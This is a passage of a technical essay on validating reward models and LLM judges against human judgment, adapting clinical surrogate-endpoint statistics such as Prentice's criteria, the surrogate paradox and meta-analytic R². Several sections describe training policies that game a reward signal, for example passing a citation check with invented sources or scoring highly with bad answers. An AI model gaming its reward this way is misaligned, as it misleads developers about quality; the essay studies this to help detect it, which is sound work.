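They also tested five judges on a real set of toxicity ratings, measuring how often each judge agreed with the raters about what to block. The best judge depended on how many people who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". If none would have, Claude Sonnet 3.5 agreed with the raters 61% of the time and Mistral Small 6%. If 40% would have, Claude agreed 42% of the time and Mistral 100%. The dataset doesn't show which assumption is right, because its raters could give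 only one answer. The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine models. The judge selected by standard validation performed up to 31% worse than the one selected by letting raters give several answers.

The remedy is mostly a better rating form, one that lets raters tick every answer they find reasonable or mark two responses as tied. Lambert describes early work that used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so raters who liked both responses equally had to invent a preference. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than anything else they varied. But one rating per item on a form with complete options did as well as three on a form without them.

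### The ceiling set by rater noise

Even a perfect signal will sometimes disagree with a rater, because raters disagree with one another. Take the 73% agreement between raters from above, and assume that every comparison is equally hard. Let p be the probability that a rater picks the response most people prefer. Two raters agree when both pick it or neither does:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73, which gives p ≈ 0.84

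A signal that always picked the more popular response would therefore match a single rater's vote only 84% of the time, so a signal that scores 80% has little room to improve. Against the majority vote of three raters, the perfect signal would score about 93%.

That is the optimistic case. If instead 46% of comparisons are obvious and the rest are coin flips, two raters still agree 73% of the time, but the ceiling is also 73%. Adding raters doesn't raise it, because the coin flips have no majority preference.

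Something similar happens when people compare good systems. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) reports that individual listeners agreed with the majority 89% of the time on synthetic speech with many audible flaws, but 76% of the time on commercial systems. When the researchers split the 15 listeners for each commercial pair into two random groups, the groups' majorities agreed 53% of the time. Two successive versions of a good policy may be just as hard to tell apart, so a developer needs to estimate the ceiling from the same kind of comparisons that the signal will be used to judge.

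The reliability of numerical ratings is the correlation between two independent sets of ratings of the same items. A signal's correlation with the ratings can be no higher than the square root of their reliability. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) puts this maximum at 0.737 for ratings of how safe a street looks, with about seven ratings per image. The model under test reached 0.262, a little over a third of the maximum.

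In the programming task of Wen and colleagues, different raters' judgments correlated at 0.63, so the ceiling on a signal's correlation with them was √0.63, or about 0.79. A perfect signal has no noise of its own, so a signal can agree with raters better than they agree with one another without being superhuman. The raters' judgments correlated at 0.59 with the reward based on the two easiest tests, but at only 0.49 with actual correctness. In a validation study with these raters, that reward would have looked like a better signal than actual correctness. The ceiling accounts for random disagreement among raters, but not for mistakes they share.

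The estimated ceiling can also be too high or too low if it comes from the same ratings as the test. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) therefore estimates the ceiling from half of the raters and scores the model against the other half. A model that clearly beats the ceiling is checked for problems such as leaked test labels.

### A stronger model as the reference rater

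A developer could avoid much of this expense by using a strong model as the reference rater and testing cheaper signals against it. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), GPT-5's ratings tracked the group average better than those of 29 out of 36 participants did. But averaging several models' ratings added little, while averaging more people's ratings helped a lot, probably because models' errors are less independent than people's.

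Models are noisy as well. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 model judges rate the same responses repeatedly, and even the best gave a rating other than their most common one about a quarter of the time. Averaging repeated ratings would reduce this noise.

AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* describes a consistent bias that averaging would not remove. Fourteen models judged feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. They accepted more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. If 90 out of 100 pieces of feedback were correct, a judge with rates of 96% and 25% would be right 89% of the time, while accepting seven or eight of the ten incorrect pieces. Newer models may well catch more. However, AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* found that a high score in head-to-head comparisons didn't predict skill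 at catching errors, so a model's general ranking is a poor guide to that skill.

Such a test validates agreement with a model, not with people. Suppose a reward signal correlates at 0.8 with the strong model, and the strong model correlates at 0.8 with people. The signal's correlation with people could be anywhere from 0.28 to 1. It will be towards the low end if the signal mainly reproduces the strong model's mistakes, for example because both prefer long answers. The lymphoma researchers had the same problem when they validated one surrogate against another. A strong model can still be useful for discarding poor signals early, as long as people judge a sample of the same responses before the developer relies on the result.

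### What to fix in writing

The developer should write down the target outcome before looking at any signal's scores. Otherwise they may be tempted to try several outcomes and keep the one the signal predicts best. If they test five independent outcomes at the 5% significance level, a useless signal has a 23% chance of passing at least one test.

For an assistant that answers questions about medicines, the document might specify:

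- Prompts: a random sample of 2,000 real questions from the past month, including follow-up questions and questions in other languages.
- Raters: three pharmacists per response, with 15 minutes and their usual reference works, who don't know which policy wrote it and can mark two responses as tied.
- Time horizon: the pharmacists' verdict on the day, plus a survey of users two weeks later about what they did and whether it helped.
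- Harms: every answer that could lead to a dangerous dose or delay urgent care, with a separate count for each policy.

These numbers are illustrative, but each entry prevents one way of making a signal look better than it is. For instance, a sample of easy prompts would leave out the questions on which the signal fails. Counting harms separately catches those an average would hide, like the fatal infections in the venetoclax trial. The document should also specify in advance what happens if the outcomes conflict, such as when pharmacists prefer the new policy but more users report harm two weeks later.

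## Testing agreement on single responses

Once the target outcome is written down, a developer can test whether a signal predicts it. The usual test is to score a sample of responses with the signal, have people judge the same responses, and measure how well the scores and judgments agree. This measures individual-level surrogacy. It needs no training run, and one set of human judgments can be used to test any number of candidate signals.

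### Accuracy, correlation and calibration

Given two responses to the same prompt, pairwise accuracy is how often the signal gives the higher score to the one people preferred. Random guessing would get 50%. *WildReward* (2026), a paper on reward models trained on real users' conversations, describes this pairwise setup as a widely used benchmark setting. If a signal agrees with people on 400 of 500 pairs, its accuracy is 80%, give or take about 3.5 percentage points. Whether 80% is good depends on the highest accuracy that rater noise allows on those pairs.

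For numerical ratings, developers usually report a correlation. Pooling responses to different prompts can easily inflate it. Suppose a signal gives every answer to an easy prompt an 8 and every answer to a hard prompt a 4, and people also rate answers to easy prompts higher. The correlation across all responses will be high, even though the signal gives all answers to the same prompt the same score. Since training compares answers to the same prompt, the relevant correlation is the one within prompts.

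A reward model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often raters prefer each response. If it gives response A a 73% chance of being preferred in each of 1,000 pairs, raters should prefer A in about 730 of them. To calculate the expected calibration error, researchers group the predictions by confidence, find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of predictions that were right, and average the gaps.

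A signal can rank responses well and still be badly calibrated. If a developer multiplies all of a reward model's scores by ten, its pairwise accuracy stays the same, but a one-point lead that implied a 73% chance of being preferred becomes a ten-point lead that implies a 99.995% chance. In practice, accuracy and calibration often improve together. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports that an untrained 32-billion-parameter model had 70% accuracy and 27% calibration error on a standard benchmark, while the best reward model had 91% and 5%.

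Poor calibration is also fairly easy to repair. *WildReward* used half of its pairs to fit a formula that turns score differences into probabilities. On the other half, the average calibration gap was under 3%. LLM judges need a different method because they often output only a verdict. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) fine-tuned judges to output the probability that people would prefer one response, so a 70–30 split among raters should produce a prediction of about 70%.

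Calibration lets a developer turn scores into a forecast. If 80% of the responses that pass a check are good, and 40% of those that fail it are good, the developer can predict the overall share of good responses from the pass rate. The forecast is correct only while those two percentages stay the same.

### How agreement can coexist with a worse policy

Suppose a developer has measured those percentages on the starting model and then trains on the check. The numbers here are invented:

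| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that pass | 50% | 90% |
| Good responses among those that pass | 80% | 55% |
| Good responses among those that fail | 40% | 30% |
| Good responses overall | 60% | 52.5% |

The old percentages, applied to the new pass rate, predict a large improvement:

0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%

But the true figure is:

0.9 × 55% + 0.1 × 30% = 52.5%

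In this example of the surrogate paradox, training raises the pass rate by 40 points but the share of good responses falls by 7.5 points, even though passing responses are better than failing ones both before and after training.

The agreement test would not have revealed the problem. If the developer draws one good and one bad response from the starting model and exactly one passes, it is the good one 86% of the time. For the trained model, the figure is 74%, which is lower but still respectable. Pooling equal numbers of responses from the two models doesn't help either. The signal still looks useful, because 64% of passing responses are good, compared with 38% of failing ones. The developer can see the problem only by comparing passing responses from one model with passing responses from the other.

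This could happen if, for example, the check is whether an answer cites a source, the starting model mostly cites sources in correct answers, and training teaches it to cite them nearly everywhere. That alone would lower the percentages without making any answer worse, because weaker answers would move into the passing group. If 40 of every 100 answers gained a citation and otherwise stayed the same, and 17 of those 40 were good, then 63% of passing answers and 30% of failing ones would be good, and the overall share would still be 60%. So most of the fall from 80% to 55% could come from answers changing groups. The remaining fall, from 63% to 55%, means the answers did get worse, perhaps because the model now builds them around sources it has invented.

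### Prentice's criteria

The biostatistician Ross Prentice defined a surrogate in a way that would make this kind of forecast safe. In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989), he required that a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome.

Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome. In training, Z is which policy wrote the response, S is its score and Y is the human judgment. Accounts of Prentice's criteria usually list four:

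- P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S). Once the score is known, it makes no difference to the outcome which policy wrote the response.
- P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y). The score carries some information about the outcome.
- P(S | Z) ≠ P(S). The change of policy affects the scores.
- P(Y | Z) ≠ P(Y). The change of policy affects the outcome.

The independence condition at the top of the list does most of the work. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, show why with a yes-or-no outcome. The share of good responses from a policy is an average over scores:

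P(good | Z) = sum over all scores s of P(good | s, Z) × P(s | Z)

If the independence condition holds, P(good | s, Z) is the same for both policies. The two policies can then differ in their share of good responses only if they differ in how often each score occurs. In the example above, the condition fails because a passing response is good 80% of the time under one policy and 55% under the other.

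This condition is hard to meet. One of Prentice's examples is tumour response as a surrogate for death. Among patients whose tumours disappeared, the death rate would have to be the same whichever drug they took, so the drugs could not differ in dangerous side effects. The death rate would also have to be the same among patients whose tumours did not disappear. That may fail if one drug partly shrinks more of those tumours, and Prentice suggests adding categories for partial response. A pass mark on a reward signal has the same weakness. If training replaces excellent answers with barely passing ones, the pass rate stays the same, but the raw score might fall. A finer score doesn't help when the policy has learned to get high scores with bad answers.

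Prentice also tied the definition to the treatments under comparison. Blood pressure might be a surrogate for heart disease when researchers compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but it is unlikely to be one when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol. The claim that a reward model is a valid surrogate is likewise incomplete unless it specifies the comparison. The reward model might be a valid surrogate for comparing two sizes of the same model, but not for comparing a model before and after training on that reward.

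Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding surrogates that meet the standard, partly because of the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial. Blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol differed substantially between the trial's two groups, but deaths from heart disease did not differ as expected. Patients may need years to benefit from lowering a risk factor, and may never fully recover from the time when it was high.

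Freedman and colleagues suggest two steps for testing the independence condition, and these apply directly to responses from two policies. The developer first tests whether the relation between score and human judgment has a different shape for each policy. If it doesn't, the developer fits one relation for both and tests whether human judgment still differs between the policies at a given score. A significant result at either step is strong evidence against the signal.

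A non-significant result is weak evidence that the share of good answers among passing responses is the same for both policies. The developer hopes there is no difference, and a small study is likely to fail to reject that hypothesis even if it is false. For example, if the share fell from 80% to 70%, a standard test with 50 passing responses from each policy would miss the drop about four times out of five.

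### The proportion of the effect explained

Because of this problem, Freedman and colleagues proposed estimating how much of the treatment's effect the surrogate accounts for:

proportion explained = 1 − (effect after adjusting for the surrogate ÷ total effect)

If the adjusted effect is zero, the surrogate explains everything and the proportion is 1. If adjusting changes nothing, the proportion is 0.

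They tried this on a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 3,806 men with high cholesterol. Over about seven years, 6.9% of the men on the drug had a heart attack or died of heart disease, compared with 8.8% on placebo. Adjusting for cholesterol levels after one year halved the drug's estimated effect, so cholesterol explained about 50% of it, but the 95% confidence interval for that share ran from 7% to 591%.

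The interval is so wide because the formula divides by the total effect, which was only about twice its standard error. When the denominator could plausibly be close to zero, the ratio could be almost anything. Freedman and colleagues calculated that even if a surrogate truly explained the whole effect, a study with a total effect of two standard errors would have at most a 39% chance of showing that the surrogate explains at least half of it. With four standard errors, that chance rises to as much as 92%, but the chance of showing that the surrogate explains at least three quarters is still only about 25%.

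If a new policy raises the share of good responses from 60% to 65%, a developer needs about 3,000 rated responses from each policy for the difference to reach four standard errors. By then the developer already knows that the new policy is better, so the proportion explained could only help them decide whether to trust the signal next time.

It also isn't really a proportion, because it can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Jointly Longitudinal Outcomes and Surrogate Markers* (2026) notes that this can happen when the remaining effect, after adjusting for the surrogate, is negative. In the training example, the higher pass rate would have added 16 points at the old percentages, but quality at a given score fell by enough to remove 23.5. The total is −7.5, so the proportion explained by the signal is −213%. If the loss had been 14 points, the total would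 have been +2 and the proportion 800%, and a loss of 15 points would have made it 1,600%. Reporting the gain through the signal and the loss at a given score as two separate numbers is much more informative.

### Principal stratification

Prentice's approach compares patients who ended up with the same surrogate value, but these patients may differ in other ways. Someone whose blood pressure is normal without treatment may be healthier than someone who needs a drug to reach that level. In 2002 Frangakis and Rubin proposed a causal alternative, principal stratification, which groups patients by the surrogate values they would have under each treatment. Patients in a group are therefore alike in this respect, and the treatment can't change a patient's group.

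According to Roberts, Elliott and Taylor (2022), in *Surrogacy Validation for Time-to-Event Outcomes with Illness-Death Frailty Models*, when a surrogate is good, the treatment should have an average effect on the outcome among patients whose surrogate it would change, and no average effect among the patients whose surrogate it would not change.

Medical researchers usually see only one of the two values for each patient and must rely on modelling assumptions to fill in the other. A developer can observe both by comparing the old and new policies' answers to each prompt. The prompts fall into four groups: both answers pass, both fail, only the new one passes, or only the old one does. If raters clearly prefer the old policy's answers on prompts where both pass, training has damaged something that the signal doesn't measure. This is an analogy and isn't an established method for language models.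 The analogy is also imperfect because a policy may pass on one attempt at a prompt and fail on the next, so a developer would need several answers per prompt.

Comparing answers prompt by prompt can also reveal losses that don't show up in an average. In *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*, Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017) constructed a case in which the treatment never worsens anyone's surrogate and a better surrogate never harms anyone. Prentice's independence condition holds, and the treatment improves the outcome by 3 percentage points on average, yet 23.5% of people do worse with the treatment than without it. They found that a surrogate that passes the principal stratification test can have the same problem.

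### Why randomisation is not enough

A randomised trial does not prevent all this, because it randomises the drug and not the surrogate. Since chance decides who gets the drug, the drug must have caused any difference between the groups in the surrogate or the outcome. But patients with good and bad surrogate values can still differ in ways that affect the outcome.

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, gave the surrogate paradox its name and showed that it can occur with surrogates that meet the standard criteria. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, repeat one of their numerical examples, about a drug that suppresses irregular heartbeats. The patients are of two kinds, and the researchers can't tell which is which:

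| | Vulnerable patients (30%) | Other patients (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat regular without the drug | 98% | 2% |
| Heartbeat regular with the drug | 79% | 99% |
| Survive if the heartbeat is irregular | 0% | 98% |
| Survive if the heartbeat is regular | 98% | 99% |

The drug raises the share of patients with a regular heartbeat from 31% to 93%. A regular heartbeat helps both kinds of patient, raising survival by 30 percentage points on average. The drug affects survival only through the heartbeat, yet survival falls from 97.4% to 92.5%. This happens because the drug mostly regulates the heartbeats of people who hardly needed it, and disrupts the heartbeats of some people whose lives depended on a regular one.

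Prentice's independence condition fails here even though the drug's whole effect on survival goes through the surrogate. Among patients with an irregular heartbeat, 97% survive without the drug but only 10% with it, because nearly all patients who still have one on the drug are vulnerable. A researcher who saw these two figures would probably suspect a toxic side effect.

Something similar could happen with a signal that rewards safety warnings. Training might add warnings to thousands of answers about cooking and gardening while removing them from a few answers about drug doses. Users would then be less safe, even though warnings had become more common and none of them did any harm.

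A developer can experiment by changing the surrogate directly, which is rarely possible in medicine. They can add a citation or a warning to randomly chosen responses, leave the rest of the text alone, and see whether raters judge those responses better. If raters don't, the feature was only a sign of quality. If they do, the developer still has to check whether training adds the feature where it is needed.

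### Conditions that rule out the paradox

Statisticians have found conditions under which a better surrogate guarantees an outcome that is at least no worse. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out three, which go back to work by Wang and Taylor in 2002. With 0 for the old policy and 1 for the new one, they are roughly:

- Better scores go with better outcomes: P(Y > y | S = s) rises with s.
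- The new policy's scores are higher across the whole range: P(S₁ > s) ≥ P(S₀ > s) for every s.
- At any given score, the new policy's responses are at least as good: P(Y₁ > y | S₁ = s) ≥ P(Y₀ > y | S₀ = s) for every s.

The proof goes from the old policy's average outcome to the new policy's in two steps. The first step switches to the new policy's scores but keeps the old relation between score and outcome. This can't lower the average, because the new scores are higher and higher scores go with better outcomes. The second step switches to the new relation, which can't lower the average either, because the new policy is at least as good at every score. In the training example, the first step raises the average from 60% to 76%, but the second lowers it to 52.5% because the third condition fails.

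Some of the conditions are easier to check than others. A developer can compare the two policies' scores without human judgments, given enough responses. The comparison has to cover the whole distribution, because the average can rise even while very low scores become more common. The developer can estimate the relation between score and outcome from rated responses from the old policy. But checking the condition about quality at a given score requires ratings of the new policy's responses.

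Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, point out that researchers can check this condition only in an earlier study that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. In the new study they have only the surrogate, so they must assume transport, meaning that the old relation still holds. *Efficient Testing Using Surrogate Information* (2025) relies on assumptions of this kind and calls them strong and untestable. A developer is slightly better off, since a few hundred ratings of the new policy's responses can show whether the signal's average error is still close to zero, as Landesberg and Narayan test for LLM judges.

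The conditions are also sufficient but not necessary, so the outcome may still improve if one fails. A violation is a reason to collect more ratings and doesn't prove that the policy got worse.

Yin and colleagues found a condition that rules out the paradox without ratings of the new treatment. It applies when the surrogate and outcome are both yes-or-no and the treatment works only through the surrogate. The paradox is then impossible if the surrogate's causal effect on the outcome exceeds a threshold, which can be calculated from data on the old treatment and the surrogate values under the new one. In the heartbeat example the threshold is 37 points and the effect is 30, so the condition correctly gives no guarantee. In the training example the threshold is 50 points. Passing and failing responses differ by only 40 points before training, so the effect would be below the threshold even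 if passing the check caused the whole difference.

Real surrogates may fall far below the threshold. Yin and colleagues applied the condition to blood pressure, using a trial of intensive treatment in 4,733 people with type 2 diabetes. To meet it, normal blood pressure would have had to raise ten-year survival by about 69 percentage points, but they roughly estimated its effect at 1.4 points. The evidence for blood pressure as a surrogate comes from comparisons across many trials, and could hardly have come from one study of individual patients.

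More practically, Hsiao and colleagues ask how far the old relation would have to shift before the treatment became harmful. They generate many alternative relations close to the old one and count how often the predicted effect on the outcome is negative. In a simple version for the training example, 90% of responses pass and failing responses are still good 40% of the time. The forecast gain then disappears if the share of good responses among those that pass drops from 80% to 62%. The developer has to judge whether that 18-point drop is plausible, which it probably is after heavy training on the same check. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) similarly checks whether a surrogate stays aligned with the treatment's effects on individuals across a specified range of shifts.

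When there are no data to settle the matter, three questions from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele are a useful check. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists them for medical use, and for a reward signal they become:

- Could training make responses worse in a way that the signal doesn't measure?
- Could high-scoring responses be better only because of something else they tend to have in common?
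- Could training raise scores mostly on prompts where a higher score makes little difference?

The answers are subjective. For a policy trained hard on a single signal, it would be difficult to answer "probably not" to all three.

### Uses for an agreement test

An agreement test is a quick way to reject poor signals. If a reward model picks the response people preferred in 52% of 500 pairs, its true accuracy is very unlikely to be above 57%, and there is little point in using it for a training run. A developer can screen ten candidate signals on the same 500 pairs in a day and drop most of them.

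The developer should first have the judge score the same responses twice to find out whether a low agreement score comes from noise or bias. A noisy judge may still be good enough to compare two policies' averages, but it would be a poor training reward because the training algorithm compares only a few responses at a time. A judge that consistently prefers the wrong response is bad for both purposes.

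The test can also find groups of prompts on which a signal fails. Suppose a signal has 80% accuracy on 1,000 pairs. It could have 84% accuracy on 900 everyday questions and only 44% on the other 100, which are about drug doses. The developer could then send the dosing questions to pharmacists and keep using the signal for the rest. *Assessing surrogate heterogeneity in real world data using meta-learners* describes a similar procedure in medicine, which finds the kinds of patients for whom a surrogate is strong enough, and applies it to a long-term measure of blood sugar as a surrogate for fasting blood sugar.

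Accuracy estimates for small groups are imprecise. With 100 pairs, an accuracy of 44% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the signal is clearly worse on dosing questions than on others, but it may not be worse than chance. Checking many groups also produces false alarms, as does trying several target outcomes. Collecting new ratings for the suspicious group will usually show whether the problem is real.

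Having people rate the highest-scoring responses instead of a random sample can make the test much more sensitive. Training makes high-scoring responses more common, so errors among them do the most damage, but a random sample contains few of them. A developer can score 10,000 responses automatically and have people rate the 100 with the highest scores. In the example based on Dandapanthula and colleagues' model, where 1% of responses are bad and the judge scores them highest, a random sample of 100 could easily include none of the bad responses. The 100 highest-scoring responses would be almost all bad, and the raters would notice at once. This method works only for mistakes that the starting model already makes occasionally, and training can also produce responses that the starting model would almost never write.

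## Testing whether gains on the signal predict gains in the outcome

To test whether larger gains on the signal go with larger gains in human judgment, a developer has to train several policies and have people compare each with a baseline. Medical statisticians developed a method for this kind of data around 2000. The case for using it on training runs rests mostly on analogy, although Schultzberg has adapted it to changes in AI products, and Frick and colleagues have run an experiment with nine reward models.

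### The two-level model

The method comes from Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*. Its first level is the single trial. Let Z be 1 for a treated patient and 0 for a patient in the control group. In trial i, each patient's surrogate S and outcome Y are:

S = average S in the control group + αᵢ × Z + e_S

Y = average Y in the control group + βᵢ × Z + e_Y

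Here αᵢ is the treatment's effect on the surrogate in that trial, and βᵢ is its effect on the outcome. The remainders e_S and e_Y are how far a patient's surrogate and outcome are from their group's averages.

At the second level, each trial becomes one point, and the researcher fits a line through the points:

βᵢ = λ₀ + λ₁ × αᵢ + remainder

If a new trial has measured only the surrogate, the researcher can put its α into this equation to predict the effect on the outcome. For a training run, α would be the gain in average reward over the baseline, and β would be the change in average human judgment.

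The original model fits both levels jointly, which requires a lot of data. *Informed decision‐making* says the two-stage version is preferable. That version estimates the effects first and then fits the line. In simulations by Buyse and colleagues, the joint model could nearly always be fitted to 50 trials, but fitting succeeded only 44% of the time with ten trials whose effects differed little. A developer with a few runs will almost certainly need the two-stage version.

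Buyse and colleagues tried the method on 1,194 patients with advanced ovarian cancer, using the time until the cancer progressed as a surrogate for survival. The patients came from only four trials, so they split the two larger trials by hospital to get 50 units. Treatment effects on time to progression accounted for about 94% of the variation in treatment effects on survival. Using the surrogate would still have had only a modest benefit, because most patients died within a year of progression.

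Their other example was an eye disease, with sight after six months as a surrogate for sight after a year. Across 36 hospitals, the treatment's effect at six months accounted for 69% of the variation in its effect at a year, which they considered too low. So a surrogate can apparently be inadequate even when it's the same measurement taken six months earlier.

### Why one R² can be high and the other low

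The model gives each kind of surrogacy its own R², a number from 0 to 1:

- Individual-level R² is the squared correlation between e_S and e_Y, so it compares patients only with others in their own group.
- Trial-level R² is the share of the variation in β that α accounts for.

The individual-level and trial-level R² can differ because the remainders contain no information about the averages. Suppose training adds 0.5 to the score of every response and leaves every human rating unchanged. The best responses still score highest, so the individual-level R² doesn't change. But if other runs add different amounts, also without changing the ratings, the trial-level R² will be low however well the signal ranks single responses.

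Conversely, a signal can be too noisy to be useful for individual responses but still be useful as an average. If a score is the true quality plus noise with 19 times the variance of quality, the individual-level R² is 0.05. But when scores are averaged over 10,000 responses, the standard deviation of the noise falls to about 4% of the standard deviation of quality.

Real surrogates can also correlate strongly with an outcome even when treatment effects on the surrogate predict effects on the outcome less well. Simon and colleagues report an analysis of chronic lymphocytic leukaemia in which progression-free survival at two years had a correlation of 0.97 with overall survival at five years. Across trials, however, treatment effects on progression-free survival accounted for only 56% of the variation in effects on overall survival.

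Younes, Claude and Paoletti (2021) note in *Reading, Conducting, and Developing Systematic Review and Individual Patient Data Meta-Analyses* that a single trial can provide only the individual-level figure.

### What counts as one trial

If each training run counts as one trial, you can get more data points by splitting runs, for example by treating coding prompts and medical prompts as separate trials. Medical researchers do this when they have too few trials. *Validation of Minimal Residual Disease as Surrogate Endpoint for Event-Free Survival*, on childhood leukaemia, cites a minimum of ten trials for trial-level surrogacy but had only two, so it divided them by region into 28 units.

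The choice of unit can change the answer a lot. *The meta-analytic framework for the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Molenberghs, Burzykowski and colleagues, 2008) analysed five schizophrenia trials in which a symptom scale was the surrogate for doctors' overall impression of the patient. R² was 0.96 when each trial was a unit, but 0.59 when each of the 176 investigators who treated the patients was a unit. Neither figure is very trustworthy, because five points can easily lie close to a line by luck, and some investigators treated only two patients.

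Splitting a run by topic shows whether quality rose most on the topics where the reward rose most, but the developer wants to know whether a different run with a higher reward will be better. Comparing checkpoints, the copies of a policy that developers save during training, has the same limitation. Five checkpoints from one run share its data, algorithm and random accidents, so they are more like five visits by one patient than five clinical trials.

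### Choosing runs that differ

Buyse and colleagues argue that differences between trials are an advantage. If the relation between the two effects stays the same across different patients, study designs and treatment regimens, there is more reason to expect it to hold next time. By analogy, a developer could vary five things:

| What to vary | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Two sizes or two model families | Whether the relation depends on the starting policy |
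| Data | Two sets of training prompts | Whether it depends on what the policy practised |
| Algorithm | Two training methods, or a weak and a strong penalty | Whether equal gains reached in different ways are worth the same |
| Reward weights | 80/20, 60/40 and 40/60 for two signals | Whether it matters which signal produced the gain |
| Length of training | Half, full and double the planned length | Whether the relation survives more optimization pressure |

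Trying every combination in the table would take 72 runs. A dozen can cover it reasonably well if the developer mixes the settings, for example by using more than one base model for the long runs. If I could keep only one row, I would keep the last, because the worst failures are likely to come from training too hard on a flawed signal.

When the reward weights differ between runs, the developer has to score every policy with the combined reward under test. Otherwise the gains from different runs are in different units. If equal gains from different signals correspond to different gains in the outcome, the developer can regress the outcome on the signals separately.

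The set should also include runs that went badly. A developer who notices a policy exploiting the reward will probably stop the run without paying for human ratings, and so lose the most informative data point. Whether a run has human ratings may therefore depend on how well the reward tracks human judgment. Younes and colleagues think a clinical trial's data are unlikely to be missing because of how well its endpoints correlate, so they consider missing trials less of a worry in studies of surrogates than in studies of whether a treatment works.

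Runs often share a baseline, just as some cancer trials compare two drugs with one control group. *Heterogeneity of progression-free survival surrogacy by sex in randomized trials testing immunotherapy* entered each such trial as two comparisons, using the control group twice. The two points are then not independent, because a control group that does unusually badly by chance makes both drugs look good. A developer can remove this shared sampling error fairly easily by generating fresh baseline answers for each comparison, but six runs from one starting model are still evidence about only that model.

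### Noise in the estimated effects

The developer can only estimate α and β from a limited number of responses, and errors in these estimates can make the signal look worse or better than it is.

Independent measurement errors make the signal look less predictive than it is. If people compare 1,000 pairs of answers for each run, the win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Suppose the true changes in win rate have a standard deviation of 3 points across runs. Even a perfect signal would then reach an R² of only about 0.78, since 3² / (3² + 1.6²) ≈ 0.78.

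Correlated errors are more dangerous. In *Bias in Meta‐Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials*, Long, Roy and colleagues (2026) simulated sets of ten trials with 20,000 people in each group. Screening had no effect on late-stage diagnoses (the surrogate) or cancer deaths, so the trials contained no information about how the two effects were related. Yet the usual regression found a significant relation in 94% of the simulations.

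This happened because people with late-stage cancer are more likely to die of it. A group that by chance has fewer late-stage cancers will also tend to have fewer deaths, so the estimated effects on late-stage cancer and on death are correlated across trials even though the true effects are all zero. The individual-level relation thus creates the appearance of a trial-level one. Giving larger trials more weight doesn't solve this, and in these simulations it would have changed nothing, because all the trials were the same size.

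In another simulation, the true effects did vary but were unrelated. The regression gave a false positive 17% of the time with 20,000 people per group and 7% of the time with 100,000.

The ovarian cancer result may have been inflated in the same way, since many of its 50 units were small and the individual-level correlation was very high. A version of the model that separates true variation from noise gave a similar R² of 0.95, but with a standard error almost six times as large.

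The same thing will happen to a developer who scores 500 responses from each policy and has people rate those same 500, because a batch that happens to contain unusually good responses raises both averages. The developer can avoid this by scoring one batch and having people rate another, on different prompts. Scoring takes little compute, so the first batch can be large. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, the gain has a standard error of 0.14 with 100 responses from each policy and 0.014 with 10,000. Medical researchers can't do this, because they measure the surrogate and the outcome in the same patients.

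### A worked example with six runs

Suppose a developer trains six policies from one baseline and has people compare each policy with the baseline. The change in win rate is how many percentage points a policy's win rate is above or below 50%. The numbers are invented.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Run 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in combined reward | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
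| Change in human win rate (points) | +3 | +6 | +5 | +8 | +2 | −4 |

At first the developer has human ratings for only the first four. The best-fitting line through them is:

predicted change in win rate = 1.35 + 9.23 × gain in reward

R² is 0.85, but four points of pure noise would give an R² at least this high about 8% of the time.

The developer now wants to know how large a gain in reward has to be before it predicts a real improvement. Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, proposed the measure of that name to answer this question. It is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a non-zero effect on the outcome. To find it, the developer puts a 95% prediction interval around the line and looks for the gain at which the lower end of the interval reaches zero. The interval is the predicted change plus or minus:

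t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (gain − mean gain)² / Q)

Here n is 4, the mean gain is 0.45, and s, the typical distance of a run from the line, is 0.98 points. Q, the sum of the squared distances of the four gains from their mean, is 0.13. The multiplier t is 4.30 for four runs, compared with about 1.96 for a large number of runs. At a gain of 0.37, the predicted change and the margin are both 4.8 points, so the surrogate threshold effect is about 0.37.

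Most of this threshold comes from having so few runs. If the developer knew the line and the scatter around it exactly, the threshold would be only 0.06. Molenberghs and colleagues distinguish a surrogate's potential validity, which assumes that researchers know the line exactly, from its practical validity, which accounts for error in their estimate of it.

The threshold is also sensitive to the shared baseline. If the baseline's answers happened to be weak, so that all four win rates are 2 points too high, the slope and R² are still correct, but the true threshold is 0.63 instead of 0.37.

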